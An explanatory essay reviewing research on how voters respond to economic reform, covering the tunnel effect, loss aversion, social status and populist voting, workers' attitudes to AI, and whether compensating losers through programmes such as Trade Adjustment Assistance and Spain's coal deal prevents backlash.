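Groups passed many more reforms than they would have if everyone had voted out of self-interest. Some people voted for reforms that would cost them money because the group as a whole would gain. Others voted against reforms that would benefit them because they disliked the resulting inequality. But the stakes were tiny. Four points were worth 16 euro cents, and the largest possible loss was under €3. People may be less generous when their jobs are at risk.

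### Getting through the bad years

Some changes make most people poorer before they make them richer. In *The political dynamics of economic reform* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that market reforms temporarily reduce consumption even if they eventually succeed. The drop hurts large groups of people, who may then force the government to abandon the reforms.

Suppose a household earns $10,000 a year. A sudden reform would cut its income to $8,000 for two years and then raise it to $12,000 for eight. A gradual reform would cut it to $9,000 for five years and then raise it to $12,000 for five. Over the ten years, the household gains $12,000 from the sudden reform and $5,000 from the gradual one. It might still prefer the gradual reform if it can't live on $8,000 a year.

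The household may also doubt that the good years will come. Suppose it expects its income to return to $10,000 after the two bad years if the reform fails. The sudden reform costs $4,000 for certain and may bring $16,000, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 25%. After one bad year, only $2,000 of the cost remains, so the reform is worth continuing if the chance of success is above 12.5%.

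Someone who expected two bad years therefore has no reason to turn against the reform after one, unless they have run out of savings or lost much of their confidence in it. Confidence can fall quickly if a recession lasts longer than the government promised. Przeworski concluded that radical programmes tend to get further in democracies than gradual ones, even when voters would have preferred a gradual start. This may be partly because less hardship remains as a reform proceeds.

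Post-communist voters often removed reform governments while incomes were low or unemployment was rising, as this theory predicts, but the new governments reversed very little.

### One big reform or several small ones?

Suppose a programme of reforms has an even chance of making every voter $100 richer or $120 poorer. Each voter expects to lose $10, so they reject it. But if the government can begin with a small step that costs each voter $10 and shows how the whole programme would turn out, voters can stop the reforms after bad news. Each voter then has an even chance of gaining $90 or losing $10, for an expected gain of $40.

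In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled the transition in Eastern Europe and found that gradual reforms may be easier to start. They also argued that governments should order reforms so that each step creates support for the next.

People don't always learn much from a small step, since some reforms work only in combination. A small step can also create opponents of the next one, like the managers in Hellman's account who profited from exporting cheap oil and wanted domestic prices to stay low.

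According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, people who favour sudden reform hope to move so fast that the next government has little choice but to continue, while gradualists hope to build enough support at each stage to continue to the next.

The two sides also disagree about what makes people invest in new skills and businesses. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, a small change may not be worth adapting to, because nobody would pay $4,000 for a course that will raise their income by $500. Dewatripont and Roland reply, in effect, that a sudden change can make people put off investing until they see how it turns out. Either could be true, depending on how much it costs to adapt and how uncertain the outcome is.

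The evidence doesn't settle the argument between gradual and rapid reform. *Gradualism versus Big Bang* used earlier research on post-communist countries to simulate both strategies, and found that even a fairly small risk of reversal was enough to favour gradual reform. In a debate in an IMF magazine, McMillan (2004) argued for reform in steps in *Avoid Hubris and other lessons for reformers*, while Oleh Havrylyshyn judged that eight of the nine rapid reformers he counted in Russia and Eastern Europe had done very well. But, as with Hellman's figures, closeness to Western Europe may explain their success as well as speed does.

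### When hope turns into resentment

The economist Albert Hirschman imagined a driver stuck in the left lane of a two-lane, one-way tunnel. When the right lane starts to move, the driver cheers up, expecting the left lane to move soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, the driver begins to suspect foul play and may cross the double line between the lanes.

Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, call the early good mood the "tunnel effect". Other people's success is good news if it suggests that your turn is coming, and this can outweigh envy. Senik (2005), in *Ambition and Jealousy*, writes the effect of B's income on A's wellbeing as the sum of these two parts:

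effect on A = (value to A of higher expected income × how much B's success raises A's expected income) + A's direct feeling about B's success

Other people's gains make an envious person feel worse off, unless he expects to gain enough himself. Suppose a worker's neighbour gets a raise of $10,000, and the worker's envy feels as bad as losing $1,000. At first, he thinks he has a 30% chance of getting the same raise, which is worth $3,000 to him, so overall he feels $2,000 better off. Five years later his pay hasn't changed and he puts his chances at 5%, worth $500, so overall he feels $500 worse off.

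Hirschman stressed that this can happen just because time passes, without a recession, and that rulers may get no warning. His theory therefore predicts calm at the start of a change and anger later, the opposite of the timing in Fernandez and Rodrik's example.

For the tunnel effect to work, people have to think that what happened to the winners could happen to them. Hirschman expected people to have little patience with inequality, even early on, where most gains went to foreigners or to one ethnic, religious or regional group, or where people put success down to favouritism. People who put it down to luck have more reason to hope. He also reasoned that more united countries might see worse conflict in the end, because people there would tolerate inequality for longer and then be more disappointed. He left it to historians to test this.

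One of his examples was a 1961 survey in the favelas, or poor settlements, of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half the residents said their situation had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most residents thought industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, usually because others had found jobs.

Russians in the 1990s showed some of the same hope. Senik (2004), in *When information dominates comparison*, followed 4,685 people from 1994 to 2000 and found that other people's incomes affected their satisfaction by giving them information about their own prospects, rather than through envy. Ravallion and Lokshin (2000), in *Who wants to redistribute*, analysed a 1996 survey and found that Russians who expected their living standards to fall were more likely to support redistribution, especially if they were already well off. Those who expected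 their living standards to rise were less likely to support it.

Americans also seem to tolerate more inequality when there are more opportunities to move up, as respondents did in *The Great Gatsby Tradeoff*, a 2023 survey experiment with about 20,000 people.

There is less evidence for the later anger. Poland, where many people came to resent inequality during the boom of the late 1990s, comes closest to showing the full sequence. But these studies measure satisfaction and opinions, and someone who has lost hope may stay home on election day rather than vote for a radical party.

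Growth may also offset some of the resentment. *A New Old Macroeconomics of Social Cohesion* (Gangl et al., 2023) found, using surveys from 32 countries over four decades, that rising inequality reduced trust between people but rising prosperity usually increased it by more.

### Other people's gains as bad news

Other people's confidence that they will gain from a change can also be a reason to doubt that you will. In the vote on opening to trade, 60 of the 100 workers will gain. If nobody knows which 60, each worker has a 60% chance. Once the 40 exporters know they will gain, only 20 of the other 60 workers can, so their chances fall to 33%.

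*The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) shows how this can make voters suspicious of any policy that other people support. In the paper's model, a majority may even vote against policies that its own preferences and information favour, but only under "adverse correlation", which roughly means that good news for some voters is bad news for others. Like Fernandez and Rodrik's argument, this one mainly predicts opposition before a change, while people are still working out who will gain.

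Some people may see politics in general as a contest in which one group's gains tend to come at another's expense. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed 20,400 US residents about this belief. Those who held it were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, but also tighter limits on immigration, so it doesn't fit neatly on the left or the right. The survey doesn't show whether economic shocks make people think this way.

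### Why a loss counts for more than a gain

In laboratory experiments, people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains (one common estimate is 2.25 times). *Loss Aversion in Politics* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2019) applies this to voting. Suppose a new tax costs a household $100 a year and pays for cleaner air that the household values at $150. The household would be $50 better off, but it opposes the tax because the $100 loss weighs as much as a $225 gain.

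Once the household gets used to the tax and the better air quality, repeal would save it $100 but take away cleaner air worth $150. That loss feels as large as a gain of $337.50, so the household opposes repeal. Loss aversion can produce opposition before a change and support afterwards, even when everyone knows exactly what they will gain and lose.

Alesina and Passarelli give the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law known as Obamacare, as an example. In 2010, many polls found more opponents than supporters. In January 2017, after Donald Trump had won the presidency promising to repeal it, a majority supported it for the first time. Opinion also shifted in favour of New York City's 2002 smoking ban and British Columbia's carbon tax after they took effect. But people may have found these policies better than they expected, which would explain the shifts without loss aversion.

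Loss aversion makes uncertainty a much greater obstacle. Suppose that in the vote on trade, 40 of the 60 uncertain workers will gain 0.2 and only 20 will lose 0.2. Each then expects to gain 0.067. But if losses count 2.25 times as much, the same gamble feels like a loss:

(40 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.2 × 2.25) ÷ 60 = −0.017

All 60 vote against a change from which 80 of the 100 workers would gain.

Loss aversion matters less to how people vote when they know they will only gain or only lose. A worker facing a certain loss of $1,000 will vote against the change whether the loss feels like $1,000 or $2,250. But if it feels like $2,250, he may be more willing to give up a weekend to protest, while someone who gains $1,000 stays at home.

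How long opposition lasts depends on what people compare their lives with. In Alesina and Passarelli's model, a new policy eventually becomes the standard by which people judge further changes. They infer that older societies will resist change more, because older voters have less time to enjoy a new policy after getting used to it. An earlier version of their paper adds that voters may not realise how quickly they will adapt.

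People who lose a good job may not adapt easily. Senik (2009), in *Direct evidence on income comparisons and their welfare effects*, found that comparisons with people's own past living standards affected their wellbeing more than any other comparison she studied. Ten years after his factory closed, a machinist who earned $55,000 there may still judge a $35,000 job against his old pay. Loss aversion predicts that people like him will stay angry long after the change.

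## Are people defending their income or their social standing?

Someone who loses a good job loses money and may also lose the respect that came with the job. Social status is the respect and rank a person believes others give them, and it can fall even when income does not. Some researchers think lost status does more than lost money to provoke political backlash. That would help explain why people who have kept their jobs and incomes also take part in the backlash.

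Several studies link low or falling status to support for the radical right. But status and income are hard to separate, because the same events often damage both.

### Where people place themselves on a ladder

Since 1987, the International Social Survey Programme has asked people in many countries to place themselves on a ten-point ladder running from the bottom of society to the top. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, used the answers from 15 countries in 2009 to study how status relates to voting. People with medium-low status had about an 11% chance of voting for a right-wing populist party, compared with 6% for people with medium-high status. These estimates control for income, education and occupation, so the ladder seems to capture something those measures miss.

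Gidron and Hall had expected support to peak a few rungs above the bottom, among people who still had some status to defend, but the survey showed this peak less clearly than they had predicted. *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* (2025), from the American think tank Equitable Growth, also describes many far-right supporters as people with something to lose.

To see whose status had fallen, researchers compared each group's average with the national average. If a group's average rises from 5.0 to 5.2 while the national average rises from 5.5 to 6.0, the group has moved up the ladder, but its relative status has dropped from 91% of the national average to 87%.

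Gidron and Hall looked at men aged 30 to 65 with no more than a secondary education. In the United States, they counted only white men. In ten of 12 countries, these men had lower relative status at the end of the period, usually 2014, than around 1990. Gidron and Hall called the declines "modest but remarkably consistent" in a blog post for the LSE. Women with the same education gained on the men in every country, and by 2014 they ranked themselves higher than the men ranked themselves in five countries, including Germany and the United States.

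These results don't show that falling status causes people to vote for the radical right. The voting study compares people with high and low status, not people who have lost status with people who haven't. Gidron and Hall could compare groups' loss of status with their later votes in only four countries. Voting could also affect perceived status, since people who hear a politician say that elites despise people like them may place themselves lower on the ladder.

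Other researchers have tried to measure the loss more directly:

- Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* describes a European study that asked people to rate their finances, political power and status now and 25 years ago. Those who felt they had lost ground were more likely to support populist parties. But it was voters on the left who more often felt less respected, while those on the right more often felt they had lost their political voice.
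- *Who is left behind?* uses a household's position in the income ranking. If its income grows by 5% while other incomes grow by 20%, it can buy more than before but falls in the ranking. The study links this kind of loss to voting for the radical right, and treats it as distinct from a worsening of the household's own finances.
- Kurer and van Staalduinen compare the status people have reached with the status they had reason to expect as children.

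### Keeping a job in a shrinking occupation

Routine workers, such as machine operators and bookkeepers, make up roughly 25% to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Their numbers are falling, mainly because fewer people enter these jobs and more leave them, though many current workers stay until they retire. Researchers can therefore use this group to compare people who fear decline with people who have already lost their jobs.

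Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, followed routine workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom for years. Workers who leave routine jobs may differ from those who stay, and events in one year can affect both a worker's job and vote in the next. Kurer therefore gave more weight to people whose careers took a turn that was unlikely given their history, which makes those who left and those who stayed more alike in the respects the surveys recorded.

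*The Declining Middle* finds that worry about slipping down the social order, rather than unemployment or hardship, drove support for right-wing populist parties. Workers who stayed in a declining occupation were drawn to socially conservative and nostalgic politics, while those who lost their jobs were more likely to make economic demands. An earlier version of the paper reports that support for these parties faded once workers left routine jobs.

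There is only weak evidence that laid-off factory workers supplied the extra votes for Brexit and the radical right, which fits this finding. But a bookkeeper who keeps her job while her colleagues leave may fear for her future income as well as her standing. Kurer's results count against present hardship as the main cause, but they are weaker evidence on whether people fear losing respect or losing money. The people who stayed in their jobs may also have differed from those who left in ways the surveys didn't record.

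### The dispute over Trump's voters

The best-known argument about status concerns the 2016 American election. Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, argues that white people, Christians and men turned to Donald Trump because they felt their dominance was under threat as the country became more diverse and China challenged its position in the world.

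Mutz used a survey that questioned the same people in October 2012 and October 2016. It covered about 1,200 voters, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Fear of Losing Status, Not Economic Hardship, Drove Voters in 2016*. Comparing each person's answers from the two years removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as upbringing. People whose finances had worsened were hardly more likely than others to move towards the Republican candidate.

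Views on trade and China mattered more, mainly because the candidates had changed. Suppose a voter's support for free trade is 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. She places Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate in 2012, at 5, and Trump, the candidate in 2016, at 2. Her own view hasn't changed, but the gap between her and the Republican candidate has fallen from three points to zero. Mutz found that this kind of narrowing was associated with greater support for Trump. She treats opposition to trade and fear of China as signs of threatened status.

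This comparison would miss people who had lost money before 2012. A machinist who lost his factory job in 2003 and was badly paid in both 2012 and 2016 would show no change in his finances. In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, Morgan (2018) makes the related objection that Mutz has to assume people whose circumstances changed between the surveys are a good guide to people whose circumstances didn't. Mutz also argues that 2016 was an odd time for an economic backlash, because unemployment was falling. But in districts exposed to Chinese imports, the political response came years after most of the job losses.

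Mutz and Morgan also disagree about why people without a college degree were more likely to support Trump. In a second survey, from 2016 only, Mutz found that economic hardship explained little of the gap and status threat explained almost all of it. Morgan used the same data but counted views on trade and China as economic. He also added people's views of the national economy and put immigration and foreign policy in a separate category.

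The table shows how many percentage points higher Trump's vote share was among people without a bachelor's degree. All the figures are Morgan's calculations.

| Answers taken into account | Mutz's categories | Morgan's categories | Morgan's categories, white respondents only, ignoring party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 8.4 | 8.4 | 24.2 |
| Background and economic | 7.1 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| Background, economic, immigration and foreign policy | – | 2.0 | 1.0 |
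| Background and status threat | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The first two columns cover the same people and background questions, but economic answers account for about a sixth of the gap under Mutz's categories and nearly half under Morgan's. Morgan prefers the last column because he thinks education may affect which party people identify with. In that column, either set of answers accounts for nearly all of the gap once he groups immigration and foreign policy with the economic answers. He concludes that the contest between the two explanations is "probably a tie".

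In *Response to Morgan*, Mutz (2018) objects to Morgan's categories. Many studies have found that people's views on trade depend little on whether their own industry or skills stand to gain, and more on what they think trade does to the country and how they regard foreigners and other races. Morgan argues that Trump had tied trade and China directly to working-class jobs, and that voters who noticed Trump's position probably heard his reasons too. Fiorina (2024) remarks of this exchange that one scholar may count as economic what another counts as cultural. Some people may also oppose trade because they think it has hurt their town or country, rather than out of self-interest or to defend their status.

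Mutz has good evidence that recent changes in personal finances moved few voters to Trump, but weaker evidence that voters moved to him because they felt their status was threatened. Morgan shows that the same data are compatible with an economic explanation, but not that this explanation is correct. Some people may also have adopted Trump's views on trade because they already liked him.

### How lost work can become lost respect

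Gidron and Hall think it is misleading to choose between economic and cultural explanations, because both kinds of change can lower a person's status. When well-paid, secure factory jobs disappear, workers without degrees have fewer ways to earn respect as well as money. Employers' demand for skills may also lead society to admire skill more and hard work less, so that a man who keeps the same job commands less respect.

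As more women took jobs and employers adopted equality policies, women's status rose. Status is a ranking, so some men may feel that their own has fallen, especially if they have few other sources of respect. Many other men have welcomed the change.

Threatened status could also explain why regions hurt by imports turned to the radical right rather than to left-wing parties that promised more redistribution. Psychologists have found that people whose status is threatened tend to become more hostile to outsiders. Gidron and Hall add that national pride is a source of status for people who have few others, and radical-right parties offer plenty of it.

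If an economic shock changes votes by lowering people's sense of status, studies that treat income and status as competing explanations can give the wrong answer. For example, two towns might have 100 voters each, but only one has lost its factory. In both towns, 30% of people who feel looked down on might vote for the radical right, compared with 10% of everyone else.

| | Feel looked down on | Don't feel looked down on | Votes for the radical right |
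|---|---|---|---|
| Town that lost its factory | 40 | 60 | 12 + 6 = 18 |
| Town that kept its factory | 20 | 80 | 6 + 8 = 14 |

If the towns were otherwise alike, the closure added four votes. But a researcher who compares only people who feel equally respected will find no difference between the towns and may conclude that the closure didn't matter. The same problem could affect Colantone and Stanig's analysis of the British survey, in which exposure to Chinese imports barely predicted the Brexit vote after they controlled for hostility to immigration.

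### What workers would accept to leave their jobs

If people value their work for more than the pay, replacing their income may not make up for losing the work. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) examined this by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

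Jacobs starts from a simple formula for the yearly income that would persuade someone to quit:

*T* = *M* + (*N*ᵂ − *N*ᴼ) ÷ α

*M* is current pay. *N*ᵂ is the value of everything else the job provides, such as purpose, company and status, and *N*ᴼ is the value of what the person would have instead without the job. Dividing the difference between *N*ᵂ and *N*ᴼ by α, the value of an extra dollar to that person, converts it into money.

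Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year, and the other rewards of her job are worth $20,000 a year to her. Without the job, she would get similar rewards worth $11,000 from family and volunteering, so she would need $69,000 a year to quit. A clerk on the same pay gets other rewards worth only $5,000 from his job and would get $17,000 worth outside it. He would quit for $48,000 a year, or 80% of his pay.

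Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their pay and rising in steps to 120%. About three-quarters would quit for 100% or less, but 20% refused even 120%. The median worker would accept 80%. So most people in the survey seem to think they would be better off without their current job if their income were safe, even though most also valued their work for more than money.

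Jacobs then sorted workers into four groups by what they rated most important in a job. The table shows each group's answers. The last two columns give views of AI's effect on national politics in standard deviations, with higher numbers meaning a more negative view.

| Main motive | Share of workers | Median income needed to quit (% of pay) | Refused 120% | Baseline view of AI's political impact | Change in view with greater expected harm to own industry |
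|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contribution | 33% | 90% | 23% | −0.02 | +0.54 |
| Community | 23% | 80% | 17% | −0.03 | +0.51 |
| Status | 17% | 70% | 17% | −0.16 | +0.48 |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% | +0.19 | +0.41 |

The groups were spread fairly evenly across income levels and between office and manual work. Workers motivated by purpose wanted the most money to quit. After adjusting for age, income and other differences, they asked for 1.9 to 5.8 percentage points more than those motivated by pay, depending on how Jacobs treated people who refused every offer. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $1,100 to $3,500 a year.

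Status-driven workers asked for the least money, although they should have asked for a lot if people cling to their jobs for status. Jacobs suggests that they see the money as a way to reach something better. Given a guaranteed income, 55% of them would look for other paid work or start a business, compared with 39% of workers motivated by pay. But after adjusting for other differences, the other two groups were almost as likely to want this, so this desire can explain only part of why status-driven workers asked for less. They were also more confident of finding another good job.

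The gap between status-driven and pay-motivated workers is also uncertain. Among people who accepted an offer, status-driven workers asked for about two percentage points less than pay-motivated workers after adjustments. When Jacobs included those who refused every offer, the difference was no longer statistically significant. He also measured the importance of status with a single question, and used a tie-breaking rule to group about a third of workers because they rated two or three motives equally highly.

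Choosing to leave a job is also different from losing it. A manager might happily give up her job for a guaranteed income and a chance to start a company, but feel humiliated if her employer replaced her with software. The survey's results on quitting therefore don't rule out a backlash over lost status.

### Who reacts to the threat of AI?

At baseline, workers motivated by pay had the most negative view of AI's political impact, and those motivated by status had the least negative. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a simple status theory.

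Every group of workers took a more negative view of AI's political impact when they expected AI to reduce the number or quality of jobs in their industry. The three groups motivated by something other than pay reacted more strongly than the group motivated by pay. Status-driven workers reacted the least of those three, so purpose and community seem to matter at least as much as status.

This pattern depends on how Jacobs measures the threat. When he used people's estimates of how likely AI was to replace their job, those who felt more at risk were less negative about AI's political impact. Many of them apparently didn't see replacement as bad news. Among workers who expected AI to replace them, 54% of those motivated by status thought it would make work in their industry more available, compared with 23% of those motivated by pay.

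Pessimism about AI's effect on politics is not in itself a backlash. Workers who expected AI to harm their industry were no more likely to favour right-wing or populist parties, and those motivated by purpose or status were less likely to. In Britain, where Jacobs asked additional questions, people who expected such harm were more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged. The strength of that reaction did not differ reliably across the four groups.

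Jacobs stresses that none of these links establishes cause. He questioned each person once, so he can't tell whether fear of AI makes people distrust politics or whether people who already distrust politics expect the worst from AI. A generally pessimistic person might answer both questions negatively. The questions about industry and politics also used the same scale, which can make answers look more closely related than they are. Jacobs argues that this alone would not explain why the groups differ.

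People's jobs may shape their motives. Someone with an interesting job may come to value purpose, while someone who packs boxes all day may decide that work is only about the pay. If so, the differences between the groups may partly reflect differences between their jobs. The Indian respondents, who were unusually educated and urban because the survey was online, were also the most likely to refuse 120% of their pay.

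No one in the survey had to give up a job. A study could follow the same workers as AI changes their occupations, as Kurer did with routine workers. This would show whether their politics change when their pay falls, when their social standing falls, or only when both do.

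## Does compensating the losers prevent a backlash?

Compensation can soften a backlash when it reaches the people who lost out. But governments often deliver much less than they promise, and countries with generous welfare states have had backlashes too. Tariffs, which are meant to protect jobs rather than compensate people for losing them, have won votes even where they saved few jobs.

### Why winners seldom pay

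In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, 60 of 100 workers would gain 20% of a year's pay from trade and 40 would lose as much, but only 40 of the winners know in advance that they will gain. A tax of 13.3% of a year's pay on each winner would repay the losers in full and leave every winner 6.7% better off. Workers unsure whether they would win or lose could safely vote for this package if they trusted it. But once trade is open, the 60 winners are the majority and can abolish the tax. Unsure workers who expect this will vote against opening trade.

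A promise to compensate the losers is believable only if they will still have the power to enforce it. Economists call this a commitment problem. *Redistributive Promises and the Adoption of Economic Reform* (Jain and Mukand, 2003) adds compensation to a model of economic reform.

*Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2013) argues that the same problem can halt a reform that is going well. Suppose the first stage of a reform leaves 45 workers better off and 55 worse off. The 55 are the majority, so they tax the winners and receive $3,000 a year each. A second stage would move ten of the 55 into jobs that pay $10,000 a year more, but nobody knows in advance which ten. There would then be 55 winners, a majority, and they would end the payments. Each current loser would therefore give up a certain $3,000 a year for an 18% chance of $10,000, which is worth about $1,800 on average. They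 vote to stop the reform, even though continuing would raise total income by $100,000 a year.

If the first stage had produced only 20 winners, the losers would have remained the majority after the second and could have continued safely. A greater ability to collect taxes can make the problem worse. If the government could have raised only enough to pay each loser $1,000, the 55 would have voted to continue. But *State Capacity, Redistributive Compensation and the Political Economy of Economic Policy Reform* (Jain and Majumdar, 2020) finds that a greater ability to tax winners always helps when a reform's winners and losers are fixed from the start.

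In Peru and Argentina in the 1990s, opposition to market reforms sometimes grew as the economy improved. The commitment problem could explain this, but so could Hirschman's account of disappointed hopes.

### The postwar bargain

Western European countries came closest to solving the problem after the Second World War, when they combined open trade with generous social insurance. Rodrik describes this as a bargain in which employers accepted the cost of a welfare state and workers accepted foreign competition. Workers who lost their jobs to imports could claim the same benefits as anyone else, without proving that trade was to blame. The winners from trade would also find such benefits harder to abolish, since many of them expect to need a pension or a doctor.

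Countries more exposed to trade tend to spend more on public transfers. European populists have shown less interest in tariffs than Donald Trump, and Brexit campaigners promised freer trade. But Europe's welfare states did not prevent a backlash against immigration and the European Union. Some of the hostility to immigrants came from fear that they would use up welfare benefits.

Compensation also costs more than the sum paid out, because taxes discourage some work. In one model that Rodrik cites, America's gains from trade would have been about 15% larger if redistribution had no such cost. Most of the gains remain even with that loss, so politics is probably the bigger obstacle. A government needs workers' consent before it signs a trade agreement and has much less reason to pay them afterwards. Rodrik adds that a labour movement strong enough to insist on payment would have been strong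 enough to block the agreement or change its terms.

### America's broken promise

President John F. Kennedy wanted unions to support lower tariffs, and in 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a separate programme that offered income support, free training and help with moving to people who lost their jobs to imports. Over the next six years, workers and their representatives filed 26 applications, and the government approved none of them (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*). The first approvals came in November 1969, and by the 1970s unions were calling the programme "burial insurance".

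Congress loosened the programme's rules in 1974, and nearly 700,000 workers qualified in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut the approval rate from 81% to below 15%. Congress expanded the programme again in 2009, after most of the growth in Chinese imports had already happened, and let it lapse in 2022.

US Trade Adjustment Assistance fell far short of covering the workers who lost jobs in the China shock. By one estimate, the shock eliminated as many as two million jobs. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

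The training itself may have been better than its reputation. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some government investigators approved far more applications than others. Suppose two workers lose similar jobs in the same industry, and by chance one's application goes to an investigator who approves 80% of cases and the other's goes to one who approves 50%. Across many such pairs, later differences in earnings between the two groups should reflect the assistance rather than the workers' own abilities.

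Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those who received assistance gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without it. In places with high unemployment, they were also more likely to change industry or move to another commuting zone. But the yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that went out of date.

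A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor was much less favourable, estimating a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. But it followed people for only four years, and many of them finished their courses during the Great Recession. Hyman's longer study is more convincing on earnings, though he estimates the programme's annual return at between zero and 9.1%, a range he considers a lower bound.

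Another part of the programme paid older workers part of the difference between their old and new wages if they took a lower-paid job. Hyman and two co-authors compared workers just over the minimum age of 50 with those just under it. The payments raised employment for two years and earnings by $18,000 over four years. They also brought in more revenue than they cost, which is unusual for compensation.

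### Did assistance change votes?

Margalit (2011) compared local job losses with the change in President George W. Bush's vote between 2000 and 2004. Voters punished Bush more for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, than for other job losses. This reaction was weaker where the government had approved assistance for more of the affected workers.

Margalit found no sign that the result arose because officials approved more applications in friendly counties. The rejected workers probably hadn't suffered more from trade either, since the government was supposed to reject people whose job losses had other causes, and voters reacted less to those losses. A harder problem is that rejection itself may make people angry. If so, part of the difference comes from the harm of refusing help and doesn't show the benefit of giving it.

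Two other studies that Leibenluft reviews had similar findings. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful applications later asked for fewer tariffs, while rejected applications had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Trump did slightly worse in 2016 where approval rates were higher. All three studies rely on the same programme's approvals, so they aren't independent tests.

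### Austerity and Brexit

Britain offers evidence on what happens when a government takes support away. From 2010, it cut a range of welfare benefits to reduce its deficit. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019) studied the political effects using election results since 2000 and surveys that followed the same people over time. It found that districts and individuals more exposed to the cuts became more likely to support the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union. Exposed individuals also became more dissatisfied with politics.

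UKIP did best in places that later voted Leave, and Fetzer used this link to estimate how austerity affected the referendum. His summary, *Had austerity not happened*, suggests that support for Leave could have been up to 10% lower without the cuts. A 10% fall would have reduced the Leave vote from 51.9% to 46.7%, and even a 4% fall would have given Remain a narrow win.

The timing supports his argument, because many of these places had been in economic trouble long before 2010, but UKIP's support there grew mainly afterwards. Yet the cuts fell hardest on poorer districts, where other changes in those years, such as rising immigration from Eastern Europe, may also have had more influence than elsewhere. The surveys of individuals reduce this problem but don't remove it. It is even less certain that the findings about UKIP votes apply to the referendum, since most Leave voters had never supported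 UKIP.

Fetzer's results also don't show that extra welfare spending would win back the same voters. Because of loss aversion, a cut may change more votes than an increase of the same size.

### Closing Spain's coal mines

In October 2018, Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines. It promised €250 million by 2027 for the affected workers and investment in their towns. The package included early retirement and retraining, according to The Ecologist's *Socialists win in Spain with Green New Deal*.

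A general election followed in April 2019, and the Socialists gained about six percentage points nationally. To account for this national swing, Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared the change in the party's vote in coal-mining municipalities with the change in similar places. The Socialists gained more in the mining municipalities. From statistical tests and interviews, Bolet and colleagues conclude that the unions' support for the agreement produced the extra votes.

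Unions may have made the promise easier to believe. A miner can't know whether a minister will still be paying for investment in eight years, but he may trust a union that negotiated the terms and can protest if the money stops. This would ease the commitment problem, although the study wasn't designed to test this.

### Where spending made little difference

Gingrich's *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019) is more discouraging. She combined 20 years of international surveys with data on how each country had helped workers, for example through early retirement, public services and job protection. Workers exposed to new technology were more likely than others to vote for right-wing populists, and also for the mainstream left. Differences in compensation had little effect on this pattern. Where spending and job protection did matter, exposed workers were more likely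 to vote for populists of the left or right.

Governments may spend more where workers are in greater difficulty, so Gingrich's results don't show that compensation causes populism. Gingrich also compared whole countries, which differ in their parties and voting systems. Still, if generous welfare states reliably prevented populist voting, the comparison should have shown some sign of it.

IFOW's research summary *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?* suggests that losing income draws workers to the left, while losing status draws them to the populist right, and that benefits replace only the income. This might also explain why enormous transfers to the former East Germany did not secure lasting consent. For people who value work for more than the pay, early retirement could even confirm their feeling that nobody needs them.

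### Tariffs won votes without restoring many jobs

In 2018 and 2019, the Trump administration raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%, partly to bring back manufacturing jobs. China and other countries retaliated with tariffs on American exports, and the administration paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation.

*Help for the Heartland?* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) compared commuting zones whose industries received more protection with those whose industries received less. The table shows its estimates for average levels of exposure, in percentage points.

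| | Employment rate, 2018–2023 | Trump's share of the two-party vote, 2020 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US import tariffs | +0.07 | +0.81 |
| Foreign retaliatory tariffs | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Payments to farmers | +0.003 | +0.04 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the effects of import tariffs, calculated from the study's standard errors, are about −0.1 to +0.2 points for employment and 0.1 to 1.5 points for votes. The tariffs may therefore have created a few jobs, but far too few to revive employment. Protected companies raised their prices and spent more on machinery. Incomes in protected areas rose a little in the first two years, and about two-thirds of the increase went to owners of businesses and other capital.

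Autor and colleagues calculate that without the trade war, Trump would have lost Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024 but still won the presidency, by only about 4,000 votes in Pennsylvania. Like the other calculations of this kind, this one leaves out any effect common to all places, such as votes he may have lost because tariffs raised prices everywhere.

Some earlier results suggest the opposite. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) found that foreign retaliation contributed to large Republican losses in the 2018 congressional elections. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the largest tariff increases and most of the farm payments came after that election. The estimated harm from retaliation also shrinks when researchers include the 2019 tariffs and classify industries more finely.

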